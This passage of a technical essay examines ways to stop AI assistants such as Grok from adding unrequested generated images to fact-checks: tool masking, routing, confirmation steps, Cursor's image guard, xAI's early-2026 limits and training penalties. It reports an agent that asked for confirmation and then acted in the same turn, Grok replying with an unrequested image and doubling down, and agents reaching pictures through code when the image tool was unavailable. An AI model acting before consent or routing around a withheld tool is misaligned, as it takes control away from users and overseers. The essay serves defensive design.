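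The main reason to use a setting rather than a shorter tool list is cost. Providers can store the processed start of a prompt and reuse it, which is called prompt caching, but changing the tool list changes the start of the prompt. OpenAI recommends its allowed-tools setting for this reason. With Claude, changing the tool choice partway through a conversation keeps the stored tool descriptions and system prompt, but Anthropic's software has to process the messages again, which matters little for a short thread on X.

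### Masking the image call

Whoever runs the model can enforce such a limit by masking, which makes certain outputs impossible while the model writes. A model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all options j).

To keep the example small, suppose the model has just finished a search and has only three options.

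| Next action | Score | Probability | Probability with the image call masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 3 | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| Search again | 1 | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Generate an image | 0 | 4.2% | 0% |

Masking replaces the image call's score with minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is zero, the image call adds nothing to the sum and cannot be selected. The other two probabilities rise by the same factor, so text remains about 7.4 times as likely as a search.

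Only lowering the score is a much weaker restriction. If the software subtracted 3 from the image call's score, the call's probability would fall to about 0.2%, but that would still produce roughly 2,200 image calls in every million such decisions.

Real models write a call one token at a time, often starting with a marker that is the same for every tool. If the software masks only the image tool's name, the model may already have started a call and be unable to return to text. In the example, the image call's 4.2% would then all go to search, raising it to 15.6%, while text stayed at 84.4%. The user would sometimes get a needless search, which is better than a needless picture.

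Masking the image tool leaves its description in the context, so the model may still write "here is an image of the strike" above an empty space. This is confusing, but far less harmful than showing a generated image.

### Text-only output

Tool settings can't stop a model that generates images without a tool call, so the developer has to restrict the model's response types instead. Google's *Generate & edit images using Gemini (aka "Nano Banana")* tells developers to include both text and images among the response types in the model's configuration.

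Including images in the configuration allows the model to return a picture but does not require it to. According to documentation from Vercel, whose software passes requests to many developers' models, a request that allows both text and images may still return only text, because the model chooses based on the prompt and the configuration. A fact-checking bot that allows both therefore leaves the model to determine whether an answer includes an image.

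The safest option is to send verification requests to a model that can't produce images. A developer who controls the model can also mask the token that starts an image, just as they would mask a tool call. Some models, like the original BAGEL, generate images only when outside software switches them to image generation, so the developer can leave them in text mode.

All of these prevent requested diagrams too, unless the product sends those requests to another model.

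### Recognizing verification requests

A verification mode needs a router, software that decides which mode handles each message. "Is this video real?" is easy to route, but "No way this is Tel Aviv" may be a request for a check or just a comment. "Make this look real" is a request for an edit, even though the word "real" is typical of fact-checking requests.

Even an accurate router can miss the requests most likely to produce an unrequested image. Suppose a router recognizes 95% of verification requests and withholds the image tool from them. With the tool available, those requests would lead to an unrequested image 0.5% of the time. The other 5% have unusual wording, such as "can you show whether this is real?", and lead to one 10% of the time. Adding the router lowers the rate across all verification answers from 0.975% to 0.5%, which removes only about half of the unrequested images.

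If the router errs in the other direction and sends 3% of explicit image requests to verification mode, the assistant will fail to carry out those requests, however well it draws.

Threads also change purpose. A user might ask whether a video is real, object to the verdict, ask for a diagram of the shadows, and then want a poster for an unrelated concert. If the router sets image access once per thread, the user gets neither the diagram nor the poster. If it classifies only the latest message, it may not recognize "that's wrong, look again" as part of a fact-check, and may restore the image tool while the assistant is defending a mistake. The Irish Times' description of Grok doubling down with an image suggests that Tal Hagin's exchange may have followed this pattern.

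A product could avoid much of the problem by leaving the image tool out by default and adding it only when the user explicitly asks for a picture. The router that decides when to add the tool has to recognize image requests, which people usually state plainly, but it doesn't have to work out whether a sarcastic reply is really a question. It also needs to read earlier messages, because "yes please" is an image request if the assistant has just offered a diagram.

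Generating images only on request would suit a bot that answers questions in public, though it would be a poor choice for Meta's role-playing characters, whose pictures are meant to be spontaneous. The bot would still have to recognize verification requests to refuse a realistic reconstruction of a disputed strike, but mistakes in recognizing them would matter only when someone had asked for a picture.

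### Asking before drawing

With a confirmation step, the assistant can propose an image but can't produce it until the user agrees. Google recommends checking with the user before any tool call with significant consequences, such as placing an order. Generating a realistic image for a public reply to a war video arguably has such consequences.

A confirmation rule in the system prompt, like the one xAI gave Grok in July 2025, relies on the model to wait. In *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a coding agent asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn. Its reasoning noted that it was awaiting confirmation. When questioned, the agent explained that it had bundled the explanation and the action together. (The Cursor agent that made unwanted images gave a similar explanation.)

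If a model asked whether to make an image and then made it without waiting for an answer, the picture would appear directly below the question. The surrounding software therefore has to make the model wait. It can hold the image call, end the turn, and release the call only after the user sends a new message. On X, it should also check who wrote that message, because anyone in the thread can reply "yes".

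Even an enforced pause doesn't protect other readers, and users may agree without thinking much about it, especially if the assistant asks often.

### Cursor's guard

A call-time guard inspects a tool call after the model makes it and before it runs, so the developer needs to control the software in between. With OpenAI's custom functions, the developer's own code runs each call and can check it first. When the provider's servers run a built-in image tool, an outside developer cannot check the call before it runs. Google's Python library can run functions automatically, so the developer has to put the check inside the function or turn automatic calling off.

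Cursor, the code editor whose agent had been making needless pictures, has the best-documented guard for images. In *Grok 4.5 & Composer 2.5 image generation fails*, a user with a version of Cursor dated August 6 reported that it had blocked an image they explicitly requested. The user typed "Generate a picture of a cute kitten." and the agent called the image tool, but Cursor rejected the call because it "appears to be unintended". The agent received an error with an instruction not to try again unless the user explicitly asked for an image.

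The user tried a new chat, signed out and back in, and selected the model manually. Image generation still failed with both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, though it had previously worked with Composer 2.5. Cursor's interface displayed no error, so the user could find the reason only in the tool result that the agent received.

A staff member replied that Cursor hadn't intended this and that very short image descriptions were triggering the rejection. They suggested asking for a kitten "sitting in a basket, photorealistic, soft lighting" as a workaround. The problem was more common with Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5 because they often describe images tersely. So the guard's decision apparently depended at least partly on the model's description rather than the user's request.

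After updating to version 3.15.19, the user could get a picture of a puppy from an equally simple prompt. But when the image tool was unavailable, Grok and Composer kept displaying "planning next moves", while the model GLM5.2 stopped and gave a message. The user had previously been able to generate five page designs at once, but now often got two before the rest stalled. It's unclear from the thread whether the guard caused the stalling.

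Cursor might have suspected short descriptions because an accidental call may well contain little detail. But the length of a description also depends on the model's style, so a guard tuned on a wordy model will block more real requests when the user switches to a terse one.

For fact-checks, a guard that rejects short image prompts could be worse than useless. It would reject a five-word prompt for a kitten picture that the user requested. But a model inventing a missile strike can take the city, the time of day and the smoke from the post it is checking, which would make the prompt long enough to pass. A better guard would check the user's messages for an explicit image request, then check whether the image would be a realistic scene of a disputed event.

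Any such guard prevents some unrequested images but also blocks some that users asked for. Suppose that without a guard, 1,000 conversations would contain two unrequested images and 30 explicitly requested ones. A guard that blocks 80% of the unrequested images and 10% of the requested ones would prevent 1.6 unrequested images and block three requested ones.

If an unrequested image does 20 times as much harm as a missed request, as guessed earlier for war footage, the guard prevents 32 units of harm and causes 3. In a code editor, an unwanted picture mostly wastes time and money. If it does half as much harm as a missed request, the same guard prevents 0.8 units and causes 3. So a guard might be well worth having in a fact-checking bot even though Cursor's users had good reason to complain about it.

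Developers should at least tell the user when a guard blocks an image. The user can then repeat the request, and the developer learns how often the guard is wrong.

### Other routes to a picture

Removing or blocking the image tool may leave other ways to make an image. In January 2026, a user on Cursor's forum reported that when asked for a picture, the agent always wrote Python code to draw one instead of using the new image tool. The user had tried Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.0 Pro and the automatic model setting. A staff member confirmed that other users had the same problem and that some got connection errors instead. In *Image Generation Connection Error in Cursor 2.4*, a user asked for a logo and saw the agent select the image tool, but the image never arrived.

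These users had asked for pictures, so the agent had good reason to find another way to make them. No published case shows an assistant using code to make an unrequested image after a developer removed its image tool. But an assistant that has a code tool and is inclined to illustrate its answers could do so.

A picture drawn with Python usually looks like a diagram, so it is much less likely to pass for footage. The risk is greater if the code can go online and call another company's image generator. Blocking the code tool completely would also stop the product from making charts or drawing circles on a suspicious photo, which are among the most useful images in a fact-check. It makes more sense to let the code run without internet access and have the product check where each picture in the reply came from.

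If the leaked Grok 4.3 prompt is accurate, a setting that covers only function calls might not disable Grok's component for displaying generated pictures. The developer would have to remove that component separately.

### xAI's limits in early 2026

xAI restricted Grok's image generation about two months before Hagin's exchange, in response to a different abuse, the wave of requests to undress people in photos. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, cites an analysis by the nonprofit AI Forensics of over 20,000 Grok images, more than half of which showed people in "minimal attire".

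On January 9, 2026, Reuters reported that Grok was telling X users that only paying subscribers could now generate or edit images. Hadas Gold of CNN found that the limit seemed to apply only to people who tagged Grok in a post. Anyone could still use the "edit image" button on X, or generate images free on Grok's website and app. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky". *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

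On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. TechSpot (2026) reported that X repeated in its statement that only subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account. There were also reports that users could easily get around the clothing restriction.

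The clothing rules would have no effect on a picture of a missile strike. The paywall might, because it covered replies to people who tagged Grok, which is how most users ask it to check a post on X. Its effect depends on how xAI built it:

- **xAI removed the image tool for free users.** Grok could then send unrequested images only to subscribers. If subscribers wrote 30% of verification requests and had the same rate of unrequested images as everyone else, the limit would prevent 70% of them.
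- **xAI blocked image calls from free users as Grok made them.** This would prevent the same images, but Grok might tell someone who only wanted a fact-check to subscribe.
- **xAI only had Grok refuse when a free user asked for an image.** Unrequested images could continue as before, because there would be no request to refuse.

The refusal message shown to free users is compatible with all three. In each case, subscribers could still get an unrequested image. The paywall also blocked nearly every image request from free users, so it would be a very crude way to keep unrequested images out of fact-checks.

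Grok's image for Hagin in March doesn't show which design xAI used. Hagin may have been a subscriber, the paywall may have failed to block some images, or xAI may have lifted it by then. Researchers could learn more from Wack and Warren's collection of nearly 48,000 verification requests from January and February 2026. If they recovered Grok's replies and knew which users were subscribers, they could compare how often each group received generated images before and after January 9. But if images were as rare as they seem to have been in autumn 2025, the replies might include too few for a clear answer.

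## Training the habit down

A guard or a masked tool keeps a picture from reaching the user but doesn't change the model's tendency to make one. Training can reduce that tendency. Researchers have used training to both create and remove needless tool calls, though with search engines and code rather than image generators.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first imitated example solutions, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer and allowed up to 16 interpreter calls per problem. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem.

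Hard problems may need many calls, so the researchers also estimated the most calls the models could reasonably need to answer correctly. The trained models consistently exceeded that limit. This fits the researchers' condition for a justified call, which even a tiny gain in accuracy meets if the reward doesn't penalize calls.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't always increase tool use. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models that could search, run Python or zoom into an image. The share of answers with a tool call started at 27% and stayed between 20% and 35%. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried tools, every answer that used them was wrong, while every answer without tools was wrong on 25%. In contrast, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that calls on a number puzzle rose from below one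 per answer to about one, while accuracy improved. The reward seems to increase calls mainly when answers that use tools tend to be correct.

A habit can also outlast the reward that created it. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model was rewarded for using tools in the first stage of training and only for correct answers in the second. It still made three to five tool calls per question in the second stage, compared with about one for a model that skipped the first.

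Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Spurious Tool Use* that irrelevant words can trigger needless tool calls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 mathematics questions. In one run, every factual question began with a line that looked like a web-index entry. Afterwards, the model searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics questions that began with this line, compared with 0.9% of the same questions without it.

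In a test with another cue, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the questions containing the cue were factual, but not when the share was 70% or lower. Cues that suggested programming had little effect on searches, so the meaning of the cue mattered too. The researchers ran each condition only once, but a model trained mostly on image requests that contain "show" might well generate a picture when a user writes "can you show whether this is real?"

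### Preference training and a small penalty

Zeng and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the calls. The first was preference training based on what a model already knew. They had the model make 1,024 attempts at each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They then paired correct answers that used few calls, such as none or one, with answers that used many, and marked the ones with fewer calls as preferred.

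This cut tool calls by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which earlier reinforcement learning had taught to use Python heavily, and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. The researchers report average accuracy gains of 3% and 1%.

The second method continued reinforcement learning on models previously rewarded only for correctness. Each model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Correct answers with the fewest calls earned the full reward of 1, and other correct answers lost 0.05 per call. Compared with the correctness-only models, calls fell by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

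| Training and model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, ReTool-32B | 87.3% → 94.2% (2.5 → 0.5 calls) | 50.0% → 53.3% (3.1 → 1.2) | 36.7% → 43.3% (3.1 → 2.5) |
| Preference training, Qwen3-8B | 86.1% → 89.6% (2.2 → 1.6) | 43.3% → 33.3% (1.9 → 1.4) | 26.7% → 33.3% (1.2 → 1.5) |
| Penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% → 92.4% (2.2 → 0.3) | 40.0% → 35.8% (4.5 → 2.3) | 23.3% → 24.2% (8.6 → 2.5) |
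| Penalty, Qwen2.5-32B | 94.1% → 94.9% (0.5 → 0.1) | 56.9% → 59.2% (3.2 → 1.5) | 54.7% → 53.3% (4.1 → 1.7) |

The percentages are accuracy. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so Qwen3-8B's ten-point loss on the 2024 exam is three questions. On GSM8K, where most calls were needless, accuracy rose or held steady in every case. ReTool-32B kept most of its calls on the hardest exam, as a model that uses tools selectively should.

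The penalty's large effect is hard to reconcile with one appendix table, in which three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model with different group sizes still averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls. It is unclear whether these runs included the penalty. If they did, its effect depends heavily on other settings.

### Training on When2Call

Ross and colleagues built training data in the format of their When2Call benchmark, using a separate collection of questions, and trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on it. They compared fine-tuning on the right responses with preference training. The results for the larger model follow.

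| Training | Right choice on When2Call | Correct calls on BFCL | No call on BFCL when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling examples | 49.1% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| The same, with When2Call examples added | 68.2% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary examples, then preference training | 70.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made the model skip some tool calls it should have made. Preference training largely avoided this problem, probably because half of its data contrasted a correct tool call with a faulty one, so the model kept practicing calls while it learned to leave out unneeded ones. The smaller model's correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0% with preference training and to 51.7% with fine-tuning.

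The researchers also tried an easier way to make examples, pairing tools at random with unrelated questions, but the model trained on them called tools too rarely. This suggests that thousands of ordinary conversations with an unused image tool would be a poor substitute for carefully matched examples.

### Which calls to penalize

A uniform penalty can remove useful calls along with needless ones. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented OTC-PO, a 2025 method that scores each answer against the correct answer in its group that used the fewest calls. This standard gets stricter as the model's answers get shorter. The 27-billion-parameter model collapsed to 0.01 calls per answer after 300 training steps, although the smaller models didn't collapse.

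Ye and colleagues instead set a budget for each task before training and penalized the model for evidence it failed to gather. On GAIA, a set of long research tasks, their 27-billion-parameter model went from 10.7 calls per task to 5.2, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. But on simpler two-step questions, the setting of their 9-billion-parameter model that made the fewest calls scored 63.2%, down from 75.8% before training.

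Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, penalize calls mainly on easy questions. The model writes 16 answers to each question, at least two of them without tools. If *d* is the share of wrong answers, *c* the number of calls in an answer and *c*_min the fewest calls in any correct answer, its reward *R* becomes

[d + (1 − d) e^(−β(c − c_min))] × R,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When nearly every answer is wrong, *d* is close to 1 and extra calls cost almost nothing. Across three models, this cut calls by 18% to 25% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose. However, the 7-billion-parameter model still made about one call per GSM8K problem, so it had hardly learned to leave the tool unused on easy questions.

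*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger reduction, from 98% tool use to 2%, in a model that answers questions about images. Its method calculates one advantage for accuracy and another for using few tools, and compares tool use only among correct answers. The tool-use advantage gets a small weight. Raising that weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks in the comparison, by as much as 3.7 points, so even this method needs careful tuning.

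Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 if it wasn't. Searches on the grade-school questions with the web-index line fell from 40.1% to 0.2%. Their results with the penalty cover only mathematics questions, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

An image penalty can be simpler than any of these because a verification question almost never needs a generated image, whereas researchers have to estimate whether a calculation needs Python. The natural budget is zero images, with no penalty on searches.

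### One picture among eight answers

Suppose a model in training writes eight answers to a verification question. All have equally good verdicts, but one includes an unrequested image, and the graders score it 0.3 higher. Using the group formula given earlier, that answer's advantage is

(0.3 − 0.0375) / 0.099 = +2.65,

and each text answer's advantage is −0.38. Training therefore makes the picture more likely. If the developer subtracts 0.5 for the unrequested image, the answer scores 0.2 below the others. Its advantage becomes −2.65, and each text answer's becomes +0.38.

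The two values are the same size because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation. When only one of eight rewards differs, its advantage is always √7 in size, so a preference of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.3. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that small preferences can matter in practice. A judge passed a trait to a model through a component that made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, and removing that component stopped the transfer in both settings tested.

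Real groups usually contain both right and wrong verdicts, which makes the penalty less decisive. The table assumes four of each and adds 1 to the reward for a right verdict.

| Where the picture appears | Its advantage before the penalty | After a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight verdicts are equally good | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| Mixed group, with a right verdict | +1.40 | +0.68 |
| Mixed group, with a wrong verdict | −0.50 | −1.28 |

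In the second row, the answer with the picture still has a positive advantage after the penalty because its verdict is right. If pictures accompany right and wrong verdicts equally often, their average advantage in mixed groups falls from +0.45 to −0.30. The penalty therefore works on average, but much more weakly than the first row suggests. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate advantages. A developer should also instruct the graders not to prefer illustrated fact-checks, which would remove the source of the 0.3.

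Most groups won't contain a picture at all. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of including one, the share of groups with at least one is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

About 80 out of 10,000 groups would allow a comparison between an answer with a picture and one without. Training must therefore oversample the contexts that trigger images, such as threads that already contain a generated picture. If 10% of answers in those contexts include a picture, about 57% of groups will contain at least one answer with a picture.

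Kang and colleagues faced a similar shortage of useful tool calls. They kept the model's reasoning up to a failed call and resampled from there, which raised accuracy more than sampling twice as many complete answers. For images, a developer could sample many continuations from the end of a finished verdict, where an image call might follow.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through the company's production models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

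The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common. OpenAI found that they were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, but that explained only part of this. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

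OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company thinks reused training data reinforced the habit. Rewarded answers contained goblins, some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made the words more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

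OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI also instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

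The evidence that the Nerdy reward favored goblins is strong, but the evidence about how the habit spread is weaker because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a model trained identically except for that reward.

Unrequested images could spread in the same way. A developer might reward pictures in playful chats, as Meta did for its characters, and then find them in fact-checks. But the parallel is only suggestive. A model can mention goblins in almost any sentence, while an image call needs an available tool and begins with distinctive tokens, which may make it easier for the model to confine the habit to one context. No developer has published a similar investigation of image calls, and no evidence links a reward of this kind to Grok's reply to Hagin or to GPT-5.2's needless pictures in Cursor.

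*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) sets up an experiment that trains a goblin habit under one system prompt and tests for it under others, including the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and the Codex instruction. Researchers could replace the goblins with image calls to test whether rewarding pictures under a role-playing prompt also makes them appear under a fact-checking one.

### A recipe with paired examples

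To reduce unrequested images without losing requested ones, a developer could train on pairs of examples with the same thread, tools and system prompt. In one example the user asks whether a post is true, and in the other the user asks for a picture about the same subject, so only the request determines whether an image is appropriate. No one appears to have published a test of this method for images, but the experiments with other tools give some support to each part of it.

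For a post about a bridge collapse, the examples might be as follows.

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this video of the collapse real?" | A verdict with sources | The same text plus a generated image |
| "Draw a diagram of how this type of bridge carries weight" | A labelled diagram | A description in words |
| "Can you show whether this is real?" | A verdict with sources | The same text plus a generated image |
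| "Make a picture of a real-looking bridge for my novel" | The picture | An offer to check whether a photo is real |

The first two rows are the basic pair. The last two keep the model from relying on single words, since "show" appears in a request for a verdict and "real" in a request for a picture. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that no word or subject should predict the right action too reliably. Splitting each about evenly between the two actions would keep it well below the 80% at which their cue caused trouble.

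Preference training is a sensible first step because the developer can create each rejected fact-check by forcing an image call, without waiting for the model to make a rare mistake. The rejected and preferred versions should have identical text, or the model may learn to prefer a particular length or tone. This step can also take fairly little data and time. Ross and colleagues' preference set had 10,500 examples, and Zeng and colleagues' preference training took about six hours.

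Reinforcement learning can then target the contexts where the assistant still adds images unprompted. For a fact-checking question, the reward would be the score for the verdict and its sources, minus a penalty for any unrequested image. When the user explicitly asks for an image, the assistant would earn the full reward only by producing it.

It helps to give the model one reward for its answer and another for deciding correctly whether to call a tool. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.8% on When2Call with a separate reward for the decision. Without it, the model scored 72.5% and got worse at recognizing when not to call a tool.

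The developer still has to choose which unprompted diagrams to allow. *ToolVision* (2026) compares a model's success on each question with and without visual tools, then rewards tool use only where the tools help. Researchers could adapt this to fact-checks by showing readers the same verdict with and without a diagram, then dropping the penalty for the kinds of diagram that improve understanding.

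### Testing the recipe against its risks

The easiest risk to measure is that the model will fail to provide images users request. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 200 verification questions and 30 explicit image requests, and training lowers the unrequested-image rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. That prevents 0.18 unrequested images. If each does 20 times as much harm as a missed request, as guessed earlier, the benefit equals avoiding 3.6 missed requests. The training would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the missed-request rate by more than 12 percentage points. If the starting rate were 1%, the same proportional reduction would bring ten times the benefit, so the developer could tolerate many more missed requests.

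The model's searches need a separate check because, although the penalty applies only to images, the model might learn a broader reluctance to use tools, as Ross and colleagues' fine-tuned model did. A fact-checking assistant that no longer looked for sources would be worse than before, even if it had stopped making pictures.

A penalty can also teach a model to refuse. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives a model full marks on tasks that need no tool if it makes no calls. If a developer used that rule alone for images, "I can't help with that" would score as high as a careful verdict. Scoring the verdict too solves this for fact-checks, but the assistant might still start telling users that it can't draw. The diagram requests that follow fact-checks in the test set would reveal this.

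The penalty should also cover scenes drawn with code, while leaving alone charts that plot sourced figures.

To find out which part of the training works, a developer could train one copy of a model with the image penalty alone, a second with the paired examples alone, and a third with both. The developer would then test all three on new verification questions and image requests, including subjects and wordings absent from training. If the penalty alone reduces both requested and unrequested images, while the paired examples reduce only unrequested ones, then the paired examples are teaching the model to distinguish the two cases.

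Even a successful result applies only to the model the developer tested. GPT-5.5 inherited the habit of mentioning goblins partly because its training began before OpenAI had found the problem, and image habits could likewise return through old fine-tuning data. Before training a new model, the developer should search that data for fact-checks with generated images. Deleting every image call would be too crude because it would also remove legitimate ones, just as a ban on all animal words would have removed mentions of frogs, which OpenAI found were mostly legitimate.

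The developer can also repeat OpenAI's reward comparison, testing for images instead of goblins. If a reward scores a fact-check with an image higher than the same text without one, it needs fixing before training starts. The developer should then run the paired test on every new model and after any change to the system prompt or image tool. The call-time guard should stay on until the model passes.
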